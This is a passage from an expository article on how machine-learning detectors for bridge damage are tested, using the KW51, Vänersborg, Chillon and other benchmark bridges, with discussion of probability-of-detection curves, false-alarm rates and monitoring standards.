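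Yan compared this linear detector with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which had 34.3 million adjustable parameters. The last two columns of the table show the share of changed windows each detector found when the limit was set so that 1% or 5% of healthy test windows exceeded it.

| Bridge and detector | AUC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Detection at 1% | Detection at 5% |
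|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KW51, linear | 0.925 | 1.1% | 35.4% | 38.5% | 68.1% |
| KW51, Transformer | 0.905 | 4.3% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 52.1% |
| Vänersborg, linear | 0.620 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Vänersborg, Transformer | 0.517 | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Chillon, linear | – | 0.6% | – | – | – |
| Chillon, Transformer | – | 5.9% | – | – | – |

On KW51 the two detectors have similar AUCs, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the linear detector finds more than four times as many changed windows as the other. The AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates such as 30% or 50% that no bridge owner would accept. The linear detector does at least as well at every false-alarm rate below 30%.

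The linear detector is also large, storing about 16 million numbers (810 directions of 20,000 numbers each), but a single calculation sets them all. The Transformer has to learn its numbers step by step from the same 1,620 images. It also took 284 milliseconds per decision on a small computer, compared with 59 for the linear detector. When Yan gave the Transformer complete images, which it had not seen in training, it scored below chance at Vänersborg (an AUC of 0.449), as it had on KW51.

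If healthy scores followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of them would exceed Yan's limit of 2.5 standard deviations above the median. The linear detector's false-alarm rate was close to this level on Chillon and roughly so on KW51, but at Vänersborg it was 4.3%, about seven times the expected rate. Yan's conclusion that the limit keeps the false-alarm rate near its design level on all three bridges therefore does not hold for Vänersborg.

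Yan also chose some settings with hindsight, basing the frequency steps for KW51 on the known size of the repair's effect and the frequency band for Vänersborg on a comparison of recordings made before and after the fracture. The owner of a new bridge has no recordings of a known change to tune on, so the KW51 result is probably somewhat better than a new installation would achieve. Yan has released the code, and the recordings are public, so other researchers can check how much the settings affect the results.

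### Eighteen recordings from KW51

The false-alarm rate on KW51 is based on 6 flagged windows out of 540. Yan gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, which assumes that the 540 windows are independent. But they come from only 18 five-minute recordings, each of which supplies 30 windows (five from each of six sensors). The six sensors are on one deck and respond to the same wind and trains, so if one window raises a false alarm, neighbouring windows are more likely to do so too.

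A standard correction replaces the number of windows n with an effective number

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of windows per recording and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two windows from the same recording. The true ρ is unknown. If it were 0.3, then n_eff would be 540/9.7, or about 56. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate, which runs from 0.5% to 2.4% with independent windows, would then run from 0.1% to about 8%. The recordings also come from a single fortnight, which makes the real uncertainty larger still.

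Averaging the score over each recording separates the repaired and deficient bridge much more clearly. Every recording of the repaired bridge averaged 0.00051 or less, and every one of the deficient bridge averaged 0.00051 or more. Yan's limit for single windows is 0.00055, which is why it catches only 49 of the 185 deficient recordings. Yan suggests a separate rule for recording averages, which would distinguish the two conditions completely on these data. An owner would have to set the limit for that rule from healthy recordings alone, and with none of 18 healthy recordings above it, the true false-alarm rate per recording could still be as high as 15%.

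Yan notes that a detector that flags a deficient connection in over a third of windows would catch it within minutes. But the detector also raises about 96 false alarms a day on the repaired bridge, or one every 15 minutes, so the owner could conclude little from a quick alarm.

The complete separation of the recordings is strong evidence that something differed between the two Januaries, but not that the repair caused the difference. Yan could check this by scoring the repaired bridge's recordings from the autumn of 2019. If they scored as high as those of the deficient bridge, a few months' difference would be enough to trigger the detector. Yan plans to run the full fifteen months next.

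### A repair as a substitute for damage

Tests on the KW51 bridge use a repair as a substitute for damage, although the repair strengthened the bridge. For a novelty detector, the direction of the change matters less than its extent. Workers strengthened the connections between the diagonals and the deck and arches, whereas new damage would probably begin at one connection.

Suppose a repair strengthens twenty equally important connections and raises a 5 Hz frequency by 2%, or 0.1 Hz. One failed connection would then change the frequency by about 0.005 Hz, a tenth of the 0.05 Hz spacing between points in Yan's spectra. A detector could pass the test on the whole repair and still be unable to detect the first failed connection.

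The repair may also have left the connections stiffer than they were when the bridge was new. If so, the baseline describes a strengthened bridge, and part of the difference comes from added steel rather than lost stiffness. No recordings exist from before the deficiency, so nobody can separate the two effects.

*Monitoring Railway Bridge KW51 Before, During, and After Retrofitting* describes more data than Yan used, including strain on the deck, diagonals and rails, movement at the supports, temperature, humidity and two train passages a day. A single weak connection should affect the strain on nearby diagonals much more than the frequencies of the whole bridge.

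### The fracture at Vänersborg

*Dataset for damage detection retrieved from a monitored bridge* (Leander, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) describes a crack that ran through the bottom flange and part of the web of a truss member supporting the counterweight of the Vänersborg bridge. It happened on 9 March 2023, during an opening that began at 23:45. Two strain gauges near the crack, SG9 and SG10, recorded a sudden change, and an accelerometer reading jumped at the same instant. The monitoring company's software raised an alarm, and the bridge manager ordered an emergency inspection, which found the crack. The detection led to the bridge's closure (Rosengren, *Access the dataset from Vänersborg bridge*). Crews later strengthened the cracked member and its twin on the other side, and the owner plans to replace the bridge.

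Yan's detector, tested on the same event, flagged a smaller share of windows from after the fracture (9 of 400, about 2%) than from before it (31 of 720, about 4%).

One likely reason is that Yan used the five accelerometers and left out the sixteen strain gauges. A crack in one member barely changes how the whole bridge vibrates, but it forces the load in that member to take another path, which immediately changes the strain beside the crack.

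The recordings also cover bridge openings, in which a minute of lifting differs greatly from a minute of standing open. Yan's detector treats all minutes alike, so its baseline must be wide enough to cover every stage of an opening. The monitoring equipment weakened vibrations above about 50 Hz before storing them, but Yan's images for this bridge extend to 99.5 Hz, so about half of each image covers frequencies with little usable signal.

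Yan excluded the recording of the bridge opening in which the fracture occurred from the test. That is reasonable for testing whether the bridge behaved differently afterwards, but this recording contains the clearest sign of the crack in the accelerometer data, and a detector running live would have received it.

Bayane, Nyman and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Crack Detection in Bridges Using Monitoring and Machine Learning*, report detecting a crack in what is evidently the same bridge. They separated the data into openings, closings and train passages, then calculated features for each event from strain gauges, accelerometers and a temperature sensor. An isolation forest, which scores each event by how few random splits of the data separate it from the others, gave high scores to the events during and after the cracking. It was more robust than a one-class support vector machine. That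 comparison is based on one crack, and the study took place after the damage was known.

Nobody appears to have run both approaches on the same sensors, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the strain gauges and how much from sorting the data by event. The position of the gauges certainly helped, since half of them were on the counterweight structure, where the crack happened to form.

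*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same strain data to estimate when a manager should close the bridge. The method weighs the cost of a closure against the probability and cost of a collapse. At the time of the crack, only the two gauges near it stood out. Even so, the method would have issued no warning if the manager looked ahead only as far as the next two openings, or up to a month. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited severity of the damage and to their cost estimates, and find that a higher cost of collapse would trigger an immediate warning.

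The test also gave the method data from the five openings after each decision, which a manager would not have had. Even so, the test illustrates that finding a crack and deciding whether to close a bridge are separate problems. The real manager did not need a precise probability of collapse and sent inspectors, who could measure the crack.

### Six hours of recordings from Chillon

Chillon's 4,136 healthy test windows come from eleven sensors, so they cover only 376 minutes, or about 38 ten-minute recordings, made between 26 March and 8 June 2017. The linear detector flagged 23 of the windows and the Transformer about 245.

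Yan's counts imply roughly 190 recordings over eleven weeks. If they were spread evenly, most test recordings had a training recording from the same day or the day before. The result therefore measures false alarms in weather the training data already covered. A stricter test on the same data would train the model on the March and April recordings and test it on those from May and June, when the bridge was warmer.

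A sample this small can also easily miss rare conditions. If one day in fifty brought weather that set off alarms all day, and the 38 recordings all came from different days, there would be about a 46% chance (0.98³⁸) that none of them fell on such a day. A monitor that had passed the test could then raise alarms on about seven days a year. Even at the measured rate of 0.56%, eleven sensors that each produce a decision every minute would raise about 88 false alarms a day.

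Yan estimates that monitoring would cost about $224 per bridge per year across 10,000 bridges, compared with $2,500 to $7,500 for routine visual inspection. A single needless call-out could cost more than a year of monitoring, so monitoring is cheap only if alarms are rare.

### What the benchmark bridges contain

Among the other benchmark bridges, the Z24 has the longest list of known damage, and *SpectralTCN* gives the date of each step. Engineers lowered the pier by 20 mm on 10 August 1998 and ruptured the last tendons on 8 September.

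Engineers built the openLAB research bridge to damage it. *Monitoring data of the openLAB research bridge* (Jansen, Herbers and colleagues, 2025) describes nine months of data from the undamaged bridge, February to October 2024, as the start of a planned one-year reference period. The damage tests followed in May 2025, and Jian and colleagues tried their network on them. According to the load-test record *Monitoring Data of the openLAB Research Bridge* (2025), hydraulic jacks loaded one girder with up to 400 kN, until its prestressing steel yielded. The next day, engineers cut strands at three places.

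Conditions on the bridge changed several times during the nine months. Engineers poured the concrete deck on 1 February 2024, and the bridge's frequencies rose as the concrete hardened. They lowered the scaffolding three weeks later, placed a 4.1-tonne test vehicle on the bridge in April and raised its weight to 4.9 tonnes in June. For twelve days in July and August, a prop kept one girder from sagging, as a deliberate test of whether a monitor would detect the change. A model trained on all nine months as "healthy" data would also learn the prop as normal.

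The vibration data cover even less. The bridge hardly moves on its own, and the first recordings, five minutes every hour, were too weak to analyse. From 1 May, the system recorded 70 seconds whenever vibration passed a set level. By the end of October this had produced 523 files, or about ten hours of data, none of it from winter. Jansen and colleagues also list a faulty cable, interference from the power supply, clocks that were off by a few minutes and unscheduled vehicle crossings. These flaws are useful to researchers because real monitoring systems have them too.

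Ponte Moesa is a Swiss concrete box-girder bridge that went out of service in 2019. *Ponte Moesa Campagnola* (2025) reports a four-day campaign in which researchers damaged the bridge in controlled steps and recorded acceleration and strain.

Simulation can provide the long records that real bridges lack. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (Marafini, Zini and colleagues, 2026) provides three years of simulated hourly data from a six-metre steel beam. The simulation includes changes in temperature and load, sudden losses of stiffness, slow corrosion-like loss of steel and seven kinds of sensor fault, and researchers can switch each effect on or off.

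| Benchmark | What changed | Healthy record | Can damage and season be told apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z24 | Pier lowered, foundation tilted, concrete removed, anchor heads and tendons broken, August–September 1998 | About nine months, with one winter | Partly. The healthy record includes warm days, but all the damage falls in one late summer |
| KW51 | Connections strengthened, May–September 2019 | About seven months before the repair (deficient) and four after it | Partly. January appears in both states, but in different years |
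| Vänersborg | One truss member cracked, 9 March 2023 | 57 openings within about three weeks | The crack was sudden, so season cannot explain it. The record is too short to measure seasonal false alarms |
| openLAB | Girder loaded until its prestressing steel yielded, strands cut, 6–7 May 2025 | Nine months published, vibration only from May | Within the three test days, yes. There are no winter vibration data and no damaged data from another season |
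| Ponte Moesa | Controlled damage in steps | Less than four days | Day and night only |
| Simulated beam | Sudden and slow loss of stiffness, sensor faults | Up to three years | Yes, if the method uses the temperature |

The condition in the last row follows from the physics of the simulation. Temperature changes the steel's elastic modulus E, and sudden damage reduces the beam's moment of inertia I. The natural frequency depends on √(EI/m) and the sag under load on 1/(EI), so both measurements respond only to the product EI. A 3% drop in stiffness from warming therefore has the same effect on them as a 3% drop from damage. A method without the temperature record can separate the two only by their timing.

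The simulated beam has a single mode and behaves linearly, so it cannot be used to test methods that compare several modes, or to study damage such as cracks that open and close under load. Its temperature is uniform. Marafini and colleagues amplified the effect of temperature so that the frequency varied about as much as it does on real structures. They present the beam as a controlled testing ground rather than a model of any real bridge. *Numerical benchmark for road bridge damage detection from passing vehicles responses* (Cantero, Sarwar and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated data for a different approach, in which sensors on a passing vehicle monitor the bridge.

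### Few bridges, and damage in a fixed order

A detector that finds the damage on all five real bridges in the table may still have a true success rate well below 100%. If the bridges were a random sample, a detector with a 55% success rate would find the damage on all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). But the bridges are not a random sample. Researchers damaged the Z24 and Ponte Moesa because those bridges were at the end of their service, and they built openLAB for damage tests.

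On most of these bridges, the damage also increased with time. *ModeConv* (2024) describes a test on two beams from a demolished bridge in Luxembourg. Engineers had cut two tendons by 31 January, four by 4 February and six by 6 February, and had partly cut six more by 11 February. Each damage state was therefore measured on different dates and in different weather. If a concrete beam loses 0.3% of its stiffness per degree, five degrees of warming over the test would lower its frequencies by about 0.75%. A detector score that rises with each cut may reflect the damage, the temperature or a slow drift in the sensors.

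The same problem affects models that name the type of damage. The Z24 data contain 17 states, each recorded on a particular day or over a short period. A classifier trained on some minutes from each state can label the remaining minutes by recognising the day, as the bearing models recognised the bearing. To prevent this, the engineers would have had to return to each state on another day, but they could not undo damage such as a cut tendon.

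A few tests are exceptions to this pattern. The Z24 team raised the pier again after lowering it. On the S101 bridge, workers made repairs between lowering a pier and cutting tendons, according to *DPGIIL* (2024). Reversible changes, such as the prop at openLAB, go further because engineers can repeat them in any order and season. *Data Set of Load Tests and Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes how researchers in Hamburg put small extra masses on a concrete box-girder bridge to measure the sensitivity of its monitoring system. Adding a mass or a prop does not reproduce a crack, but it can at least show whether the monitor detects a change of known size in both January and July.

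Most bridges that researchers have deliberately damaged carried no ordinary traffic at the time. This makes the test easier by removing much of the variation that hides damage, but it can also make the damage harder to find, because cracks and cut tendons have more effect under load. On the S101, cutting through the second and third cables had no obvious effect, which *DPGIIL* attributes partly to the absence of traffic.

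The largest gap in the benchmarks is slow deterioration. Corrosion takes years to weaken a bridge and has no clear start date, and none of the real bridges in the table has a record of it growing from a known starting point. Svendsen, Frøseth and colleagues (2021) chose the damage for a test on a real steel bridge from the types that the literature reports most often, which makes it more realistic but not gradual. The simulated beam does lose steel gradually, but the researchers chose the equations that determine how the loss progresses. A detector that performs well on broken tendons may therefore fail on the slow damage that most old bridges suffer.

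### Damage found in service

The Vänersborg crack is one of very few cases in which a monitoring system found real damage on a bridge in use. Another comes from Norway's Stavå bridge, which dates from 1942 and carried the E6, the country's main north-south road. Hagen and Andersen (2024), in *Asset management, condition monitoring and Digital Twins*, report that in April 2021 readings from its accelerometers and crack gauges began to rise rapidly. Engineers traced the change to a serious structural defect, and the road authority closed the bridge.

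Within days, the authority installed a temporary fix and reopened the bridge with vehicle restrictions and round-the-clock traffic control. Building a replacement took almost a year. Hagen and Andersen conclude that the system detected the damage in time to stop it from getting worse, but too late to avoid the incident altogether. Hagen works for SAP, which supplied the software, and Andersen works for the road authority. Both had an interest in the system's success, though the closure and the replacement are public facts.

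Indicators calculated from physical models raised the alarm. Hagen and Andersen present machine learning as a complement, and recent work has applied it to the stored data. They found that reliable limits for such indicators have to be worked out. They also raise questions that no benchmark covers, such as who assesses a warning at night and whether that person has the authority to close a road.

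Engineers already had reason to watch both bridges closely. The Vänersborg bridge showed signs of corrosion and fatigue, and the Norwegian authority installed sensors on the Stavå bridge because it feared that a failure could develop quickly. In both cases, the damage developed fast enough to stand out from the effects of weather.

Two successes are not enough to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many monitored bridges developed damage that the system missed. A company has a reason to publish a crack its system finds, but a missed crack may be found only at the next inspection and never be published. On the Yonghe Bridge in China, inspectors found the damage in 2008, a few months after engineers installed a monitoring system.

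## How should a monitoring model be validated?

The benchmark tests show whether a detector found one change on one bridge. An owner who wants to rely on it also needs to know how large damage must be before the system will probably find it, and how often it will raise false alarms. Engineers can find this out with a few practices, most of which cost little compared with a bridge, though few published studies use all of them.

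### A baseline that covers a full year

The engineer records the unchanged bridge through all four seasons before anybody relies on an alarm. This guards against the failure of the warm-weather model, which raised false alarms and missed damage in frost. The main drawback is that the owner waits a year for the first dependable alarm, and that year supplies only training data. Measuring the false-alarm rate in frost requires frost data that the model was not trained on, so a convincing test needs a second winter.

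Sensor faults can lengthen the time needed to collect enough training data. Engineers monitored the KW51 bridge for more than seven months before its repair, but Neumann and colleagues could train on only four of those months because some temperature and humidity readings were missing. Many published detectors learn from far less data. Yan's detector for the same bridge, for example, used two weeks.

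### Splits by physical unit and by block of time

Test data should differ from training data in the way that future data will. Crews replace bearings, so a model will have to work on new ones, and Vieira and colleagues therefore put all the recordings of each bearing in either the training set or the test set. A detector meant for new bridges needs a test on bridges absent from its training data. If the detector will stay on one bridge, the engineer can hold out each month of a year in turn and train on the other eleven, which gives twelve tests.

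Holding out a single month, such as February, for testing is fairly lenient if January and March stay in the training data, since their weather is similar to February's. Training on the past and testing on the future is stricter and closer to real use. It also reveals sensor drift, but it requires more than a year of data.

Choosing settings by their test scores can also leak information. Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings that are all equally good, and chance moves each measured AUC by about 0.03. The best of the 20 will look about 0.06 better than it is. The engineer can avoid this by choosing settings on a third set of data and using the test set only once. Splitting data this rigorously leaves less for training and usually gives a lower score, which may help explain why so few bearing papers do it.

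### Known damage in graded steps

A detector can pass both of those tests without being able to find damage, since even a disconnected monitor would raise no alarms on a healthy bridge. Validators also need to introduce damage of known size, in steps from too small to detect to impossible to miss.

Non-destructive testing, the inspection of parts with ultrasound, X-rays or dyes that leave them intact, has a standard way to summarise such trials. The probability-of-detection curve, POD(a), gives the share of flaws of size a that an inspection finds. When each trial ends in a hit or a miss, engineers usually fit a straight line to the log-odds:

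ln( POD / (1 − POD) ) = β₀ + β₁ ln a

Suppose inspectors find half of all 5 mm cracks, and β₁ is 4. The log-odds of detecting a crack of size a mm are then 4 ln(a/5). This gives −2.04 for a 3 mm crack, or an 11% chance of detection, and 2.77 for a 10 mm crack, or a 94% chance. A 90% chance corresponds to log-odds of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which the curve reaches at 8.7 mm. Engineers call this size a₉₀.

The estimate of a₉₀ comes from a limited number of cracks, and the true value is about as likely to be above it as below. Engineers therefore quote a larger size, a₉₀/₉₅, taken from the lower confidence limit of the curve. In 95% of similar experiments, this size would exceed the true a₉₀. If the lower limit reaches 90% at 11 mm, the inspectors can claim an a₉₀/₉₅ of 11 mm.

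The main American guide to these trials is the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). It aims to establish the largest crack that a system can miss, rather than the smallest it can find. It recommends at least 60 flawed sites for hit-or-miss results, or 40 if the instrument measures signal strength, and at least three times as many sites without flaws. It also warns that test sets tend to contain too many large flaws, because small ones are hard to make. This is a problem because flaws that everybody finds provide little information about the probability-of-detection curve.

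A probability-of-detection curve applies only to the people and equipment tested. In *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*, Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022) give an example in which ten inspectors examine the same 60 flaws. They calculate a₉₀/₉₅ for each inspector and use the average and spread to find a size that most inspectors would detect. For a bridge monitor, the nearest equivalent of ten inspectors would be ten installations, and a curve from one bridge describes only that installation.

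The location of damage matters as much as its size. Cawley's *A Development Strategy for Structural Health Monitoring Applications* compares two sensors on a small beam with a 6 mm crack. An ultrasonic probe aimed at the middle finds 92.5% of cracks when the load concentrates them there, but only 32.7% when the load spreads them along the beam. An electrical method with a lower peak sensitivity finds about 90% either way. Similarly, a bridge's natural frequencies change little when the damage is where the corresponding mode hardly bends the structure.

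Full-scale tests of this kind are uncommon. In *Direct and indirect Structural Health Monitoring of steel railway bridges*, Sakaris, Liu and colleagues review 32 studies from 2010 to 2025 that used sensors mounted on the bridge. They list eight with experiments on full-size bridges. The damage in the reviewed studies includes removed bolts, cracks and attached masses of 3 to 1,400 kg.

### Twenty-nine detections out of twenty-nine

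Fitting a whole probability-of-detection (POD) curve takes dozens of flaws of different sizes. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of a handbook on damage in aircraft, describes testing flaws of a single size instead and analysing the hits with the binomial distribution. NASA has accepted 29 hits in 29 trials in such tests, provided there is also evidence that detection improves with flaw size.

The number follows from a short calculation. If the true chance of detection were only 90%, the chance of 29 hits in a row would be

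0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A system with a 90% chance of detecting damage in each trial would score 29 out of 29 with probability 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, and a less sensitive system would do so even less often. A score of 29 out of 29 therefore supports a claim of at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. Twenty-eight trials are too few, since 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052. If the test allows one miss, the engineer needs 45 hits in 46 trials to make the same claim, and should plan for that before starting. Adding trials after a miss until the total looks good enough invalidates the calculation.

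The test requires finding 29 out of 29 flaws, which is hard to do. A system that truly finds 95% of flaws passes only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹), and one that finds 99% passes 75% of the time. A system that passes may still miss one flaw in ten. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares the 90% detection rate with the target for American commercial aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. One inspection that misses one flaw in ten reduces the risk only tenfold, so other safeguards have to provide the rest of the reduction.

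The rule doesn't count false alarms. A detector that raises an alarm every time would pass it, so the trials have to include unflawed parts as well.

The 29 trials must also be independent, which is the main difficulty with bridges. A thousand windows recorded after one cut count as one trial, and even most of the Z24 bridge's many damage states build on earlier ones. Reversible changes make independent trials possible. For example, a crew could place the same mass on a bridge on 29 days spread over a year, mixed with days on which it only pretended to. That would require 29 visits and perhaps 29 lane closures, and it would establish a detection rate only for that mass at that spot on that bridge, leaving cracks untested.

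### Adding simulated damage to real measurements

Engineers can predict the signal from a flaw fairly well, at least in ultrasonic testing, but they cannot predict every effect of weather on a sensor. Cawley recommends recording signals from a healthy structure through many temperature cycles, then adding the computer-calculated effect of a growing flaw.

*Structural health monitoring* (Cawley, 2018) describes a trial of the method on a pipe. The simulated flaw grew to 1% of the pipe's cross-section over 100 readings, while the temperature varied over a range of 10 °C. Subtracting an old reading from each new one detected the flaw poorly, even with a false alarm rate above 1%. Separating the readings into independent components detected it almost perfectly.

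On a bridge, this approach avoids the problem described earlier, in which a classifier learns to recognise the simulation, because both classes contain the same measurements and differ only in the calculated change. A 7% error in a model's frequencies matters less if the engineer uses only the difference between the model's healthy and damaged versions.

The added change should depend on temperature, because a crack may have a larger or smaller effect when the asphalt is stiff. *Data-informed simulation of temperature effects in finite element models* (Kamali, Ceravolo and Marzani, 2026) uses measured frequencies to estimate how the stiffness values in a bridge model vary with temperature, then introduces damage into the model at each temperature. On the KW51 bridge, detectors gave consistent results with the simulated and measured data. However, different combinations of stiffness values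 can produce the same frequencies, so the fitted values may not be physically correct, and the model may predict the behavior of the damaged bridge less accurately than that of the healthy one.

Adding a simulated flaw to recorded sensor readings costs far less than cutting girders. The engineer can also repeat the test on a system already in service by adding a flaw to last month's readings and checking whether the alarm would have gone off.

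### A threshold fixed in advance, and blind trials

Before the test, the engineer writes down the alarm limit, the rule for combining readings and the result that will count as failure, so that others can detect any later tuning to a known answer. Yan set the main limit for the KW51 bridge from separate calibration records, which an owner could also do. Yan also reports higher detection rates at false-alarm rates of exactly 1% and 5%, but these depend on limits set from the test windows, and an owner could not set them that way for a bridge in service.

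Setting the validation rules in advance takes very little effort. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026), a study of detectors for interference with satellite navigation, stated beforehand which results would refute each hypothesis. Baweja predicted how much a new detector's AUC would fall in harder conditions, and the prediction held on the largest set of field data. A similar prediction for new types of attack failed, and Baweja reported both results.

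In a blind trial, someone else introduces the damage and keeps its time and place secret. Cawley reports a blind trial on a pipe in which a permanently installed ultrasonic system found flaws of around 1% of the cross-section with no false alarms. The smallest flaws a single inspection could find were about five times larger. The Department of Defense also wants inspectors to be unfamiliar with the specimens, to use the same alarm levels as in production, and to avoid tuning the procedure for a high score.

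Bridge researchers can hardly run a blind test on the existing benchmarks, because the dates of the damage are public. The next team that demolishes a bridge could, with little extra effort, withhold the damage dates for a year and invite others to submit their models' alarms before the dates are released.

### Checking what else the score predicts

Using only records from the unchanged bridge, the engineer can test whether the anomaly score predicts the month, temperature, traffic or sensor. If the score separates January records from July records with an AUC of 0.9, it is measuring the season. An AUC near 0.5 is reassuring but insufficient, because the scores may still scatter more in frost, as they did on KW51. The false-alarm rate is therefore worth calculating separately for each temperature band.

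To check the data, the engineer trains a model to predict the damage labels from the date, temperature and sensor names alone. If it succeeds, a high score from the vibration model on the same data is very weak evidence that the vibration model detects damage.

These checks take an afternoon if someone recorded the temperature and traffic. Yan used them to find that vibration strength drove the first detector's scores and that the arch sensors would have revealed the year. Few studies seem to go this far. Cawley found very few studies of vibration-based damage detection that reported the statistical variation in their measurements, and even fewer that examined false alarms.

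### A fresh test after every change

New sensors, resurfacing, a repair, a retrained model or a new alarm limit can each invalidate earlier test results. The Department of Defense similarly warns that any difference between the tested inspection procedure and the one used in service could make the detection curve unfit for use. A new check is needed even after a part is cleaned or ground.

Repeating the full validation for a bridge would take another year, so the amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. Engineers can test a new software version on stored records from the healthy bridge, with and without simulated damage. A new road surface requires new recordings, and a crew could again put a known mass on the deck to check whether the system still detects it, since counting alarms would not show this.

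Old results can go decades without such a check. NASA based many spacecraft designs on flaw sizes from trials in the early 1970s. When its engineers reexamined the original studies in 2022, they found that most of the sizes lacked the detection rate and confidence that people had assumed.

### Why a small false-alarm rate can be useless

Yan's detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.56% on the Chillon viaduct. With 1,440 decisions a day on each of eleven channels, or 15,840 in total, that rate would produce about 89 false alarms a day on a healthy bridge. An engineer who needed ten minutes to check each one would spend nearly 15 hours a day on them.

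The value of an alarm also depends on how common damage is. If p is the share of cases with damage, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(damage | alarm) = d·p / ( d·p + f·(1 − p) )

In an example from Cawley, an inspection detects 90% of defective parts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 5% of 1,000 parts are defective, it gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70% of the alarms are false. If only 1% are defective, more than 90% are false. New damage to a bridge is usually even rarer. If a monitor checks a bridge once a day, detects 90% of new damage and gives a false alarm on 0.56% of days without it, and new damage is present on one day in a thousand, only 14% of its alarms are real.

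Showing that a false-alarm rate is low takes many trials on a healthy structure. The Department of Defense asks for at least 100 independent opportunities for a false alarm if the required rate is below 1%, and 1,000 if it is below 0.1%. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% would still have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing no false alarms in 100 opportunities. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the engineer needs 299 opportunities with no false alarms.

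### What combining readings can do

A monitor can wait for several flags before it raises an alarm. The table gives the expected number of false alarms a day at Chillon's rate if each channel must produce a run of flagged minutes. In the middle column, the errors are independent. In the last column, each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next minute, for instance because the same gust or lorry queue is still there.

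| Alarm rule for each channel | Independent errors | Errors that persist |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged minute | 88 | 88 |
| Two in a row | 0.5 | 44 |
| Three in a row | 0.003 | 22 |
| Six in a row | practically none | 3 |

Requiring three flags in a row cuts false alarms from 88 a day to about one a year if errors are independent, but only to 22 a day if they are persistent. Real damage would often still trigger an alarm, because it stays. If damage raised the share of flagged windows to 35%, as on KW51, three flags in a row would occur about 700 times a day even if the flags were independent.

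Averaging runs into the same limit. If each score has a standard deviation σ and any two scores have a correlation ρ, the average of n scores has the variance

σ² ( (1 − ρ)/n + ρ )

Averaging more scores reduces the noise that is independent between them, but not the noise they share. If each score has standard deviation σ, the average of thirty independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.18σ. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the average of thirty has a standard deviation of 0.48σ, and the average of a million would still have 0.45σ. Such an average is never more precise than the average of 1/ρ = 5 independent scores. Damage that shifts the score by σ then moves a thirty-score average by about two standard deviations, instead of more than five as it would if the scores were independent.

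Correlation also explains why the Department of Defense lists the belief that repeated inspections improve detection as a common misconception. A crack that is hard to see in one inspection is usually hard to see in the next.

Spreading the readings over different weather helps, but it delays the alarm. The other remedy is to remove the shared cause first. On the pipe in the blind trial, the readings still followed the temperature after an ordinary correction. A later method measured how the signal at each point along the pipe varied with temperature and subtracted that. The remaining errors followed a bell curve with no visible trend, so the researchers could apply a statistic that accumulates evidence over time:

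G = max over k of (xₖ + … + xₜ)² / ( 2σ² (t − k + 1) )

Here x is the corrected reading, t is the current time, and k ranges over the times when the damage could have started. A shift of half a standard deviation that has lasted 50 readings gives G = 6.25, about the same as one reading 3.5 standard deviations from normal. Cawley reports that such tracking could detect flaws as small as 0.1% of the cross-section with few false alarms. The method assumes that the sensor does not drift and that the errors are well behaved, but a bridge in changing traffic will seldom give such errors.

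### What standards and guidelines require

The rules for inspections are more developed than those for monitors. The standards body ASTM International publishes a *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), which covers the statistical analysis. The Department of Defense also has a handbook, but it is only guidance and, according to its cover, may not be cited as a requirement.

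For permanently installed sensors, the closest equivalent is a 2013 aviation guideline from SAE International, an engineering society. As Cawley describes it, engineers first identify the parts that hold the aircraft together, usually more than 200 on a commercial airliner. For each application, they should then establish how the probability of detection varies with flaw size and the smallest flaw the system finds reliably, accounting for weather and operating conditions. The guideline also states that methods designed for inspections may not carry over directly to installed sensors.

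China's national standard requires monitoring during operation for buildings taller than 350 metres and for structures with a single span longer than about 100 metres. The required measurements include strain, deformation, wind and temperature. A separate Chinese standard covers sensors, data handling and damage identification. Cawley objects that owners must install instruments but do not appear to have to interpret the readings or act on them. He mentions no required detection rate or false-alarm rate in either standard.

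Under the federal rules that Yan cites, American bridge owners can use monitoring to supplement inspections but not to replace them. A poor monitor can still do harm if an owner uses a lack of alerts to justify longer intervals between inspections.

### What holds back use in practice

Cawley counted about 17,000 papers on structural health monitoring in the decade to 2017, but only a small number of routine industrial applications. He blames a weak business case, too little thought about who will handle the data, and a lack of tests on real structures in working conditions.

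Monitoring systems can produce more data than their operators know how to handle. The design lead of a major Asian bridge told one of Cawley's contacts that the team stored everything, several terabytes a day, because it did not know what to keep. Operators of industrial plants compared their first frequent readings from hundreds of sensors to drinking from a hosepipe.

Monitoring of rotating machines went through a period of false alarms before it became routine. Cawley attributes its success partly to large fleets of similar machines, a few well-known types of fault, and steady operating conditions. Bridges have none of these advantages. They also have large safety margins, which make it harder to show that a monitor saves money.

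Eight years later, Laflamme, Blasch and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap*, still find that very few AI methods are in use for structural monitoring. For civil structures, they blame a lack of concrete evidence that AI can turn field data into something an owner can act on. They also list methods tested on small components that do not scale up, structures too different for transfer, outputs that owners cannot interpret or trust, and risks that nobody has assessed systematically. They consider the shortage of labelled data the most important obstacle. To address it, they propose detailed computer models of each structure, which would help only if the simulated damage resembled real damage. Cawley adds that a trained classifier is harder to approve for safety-critical use than a fixed sequence of calculations.

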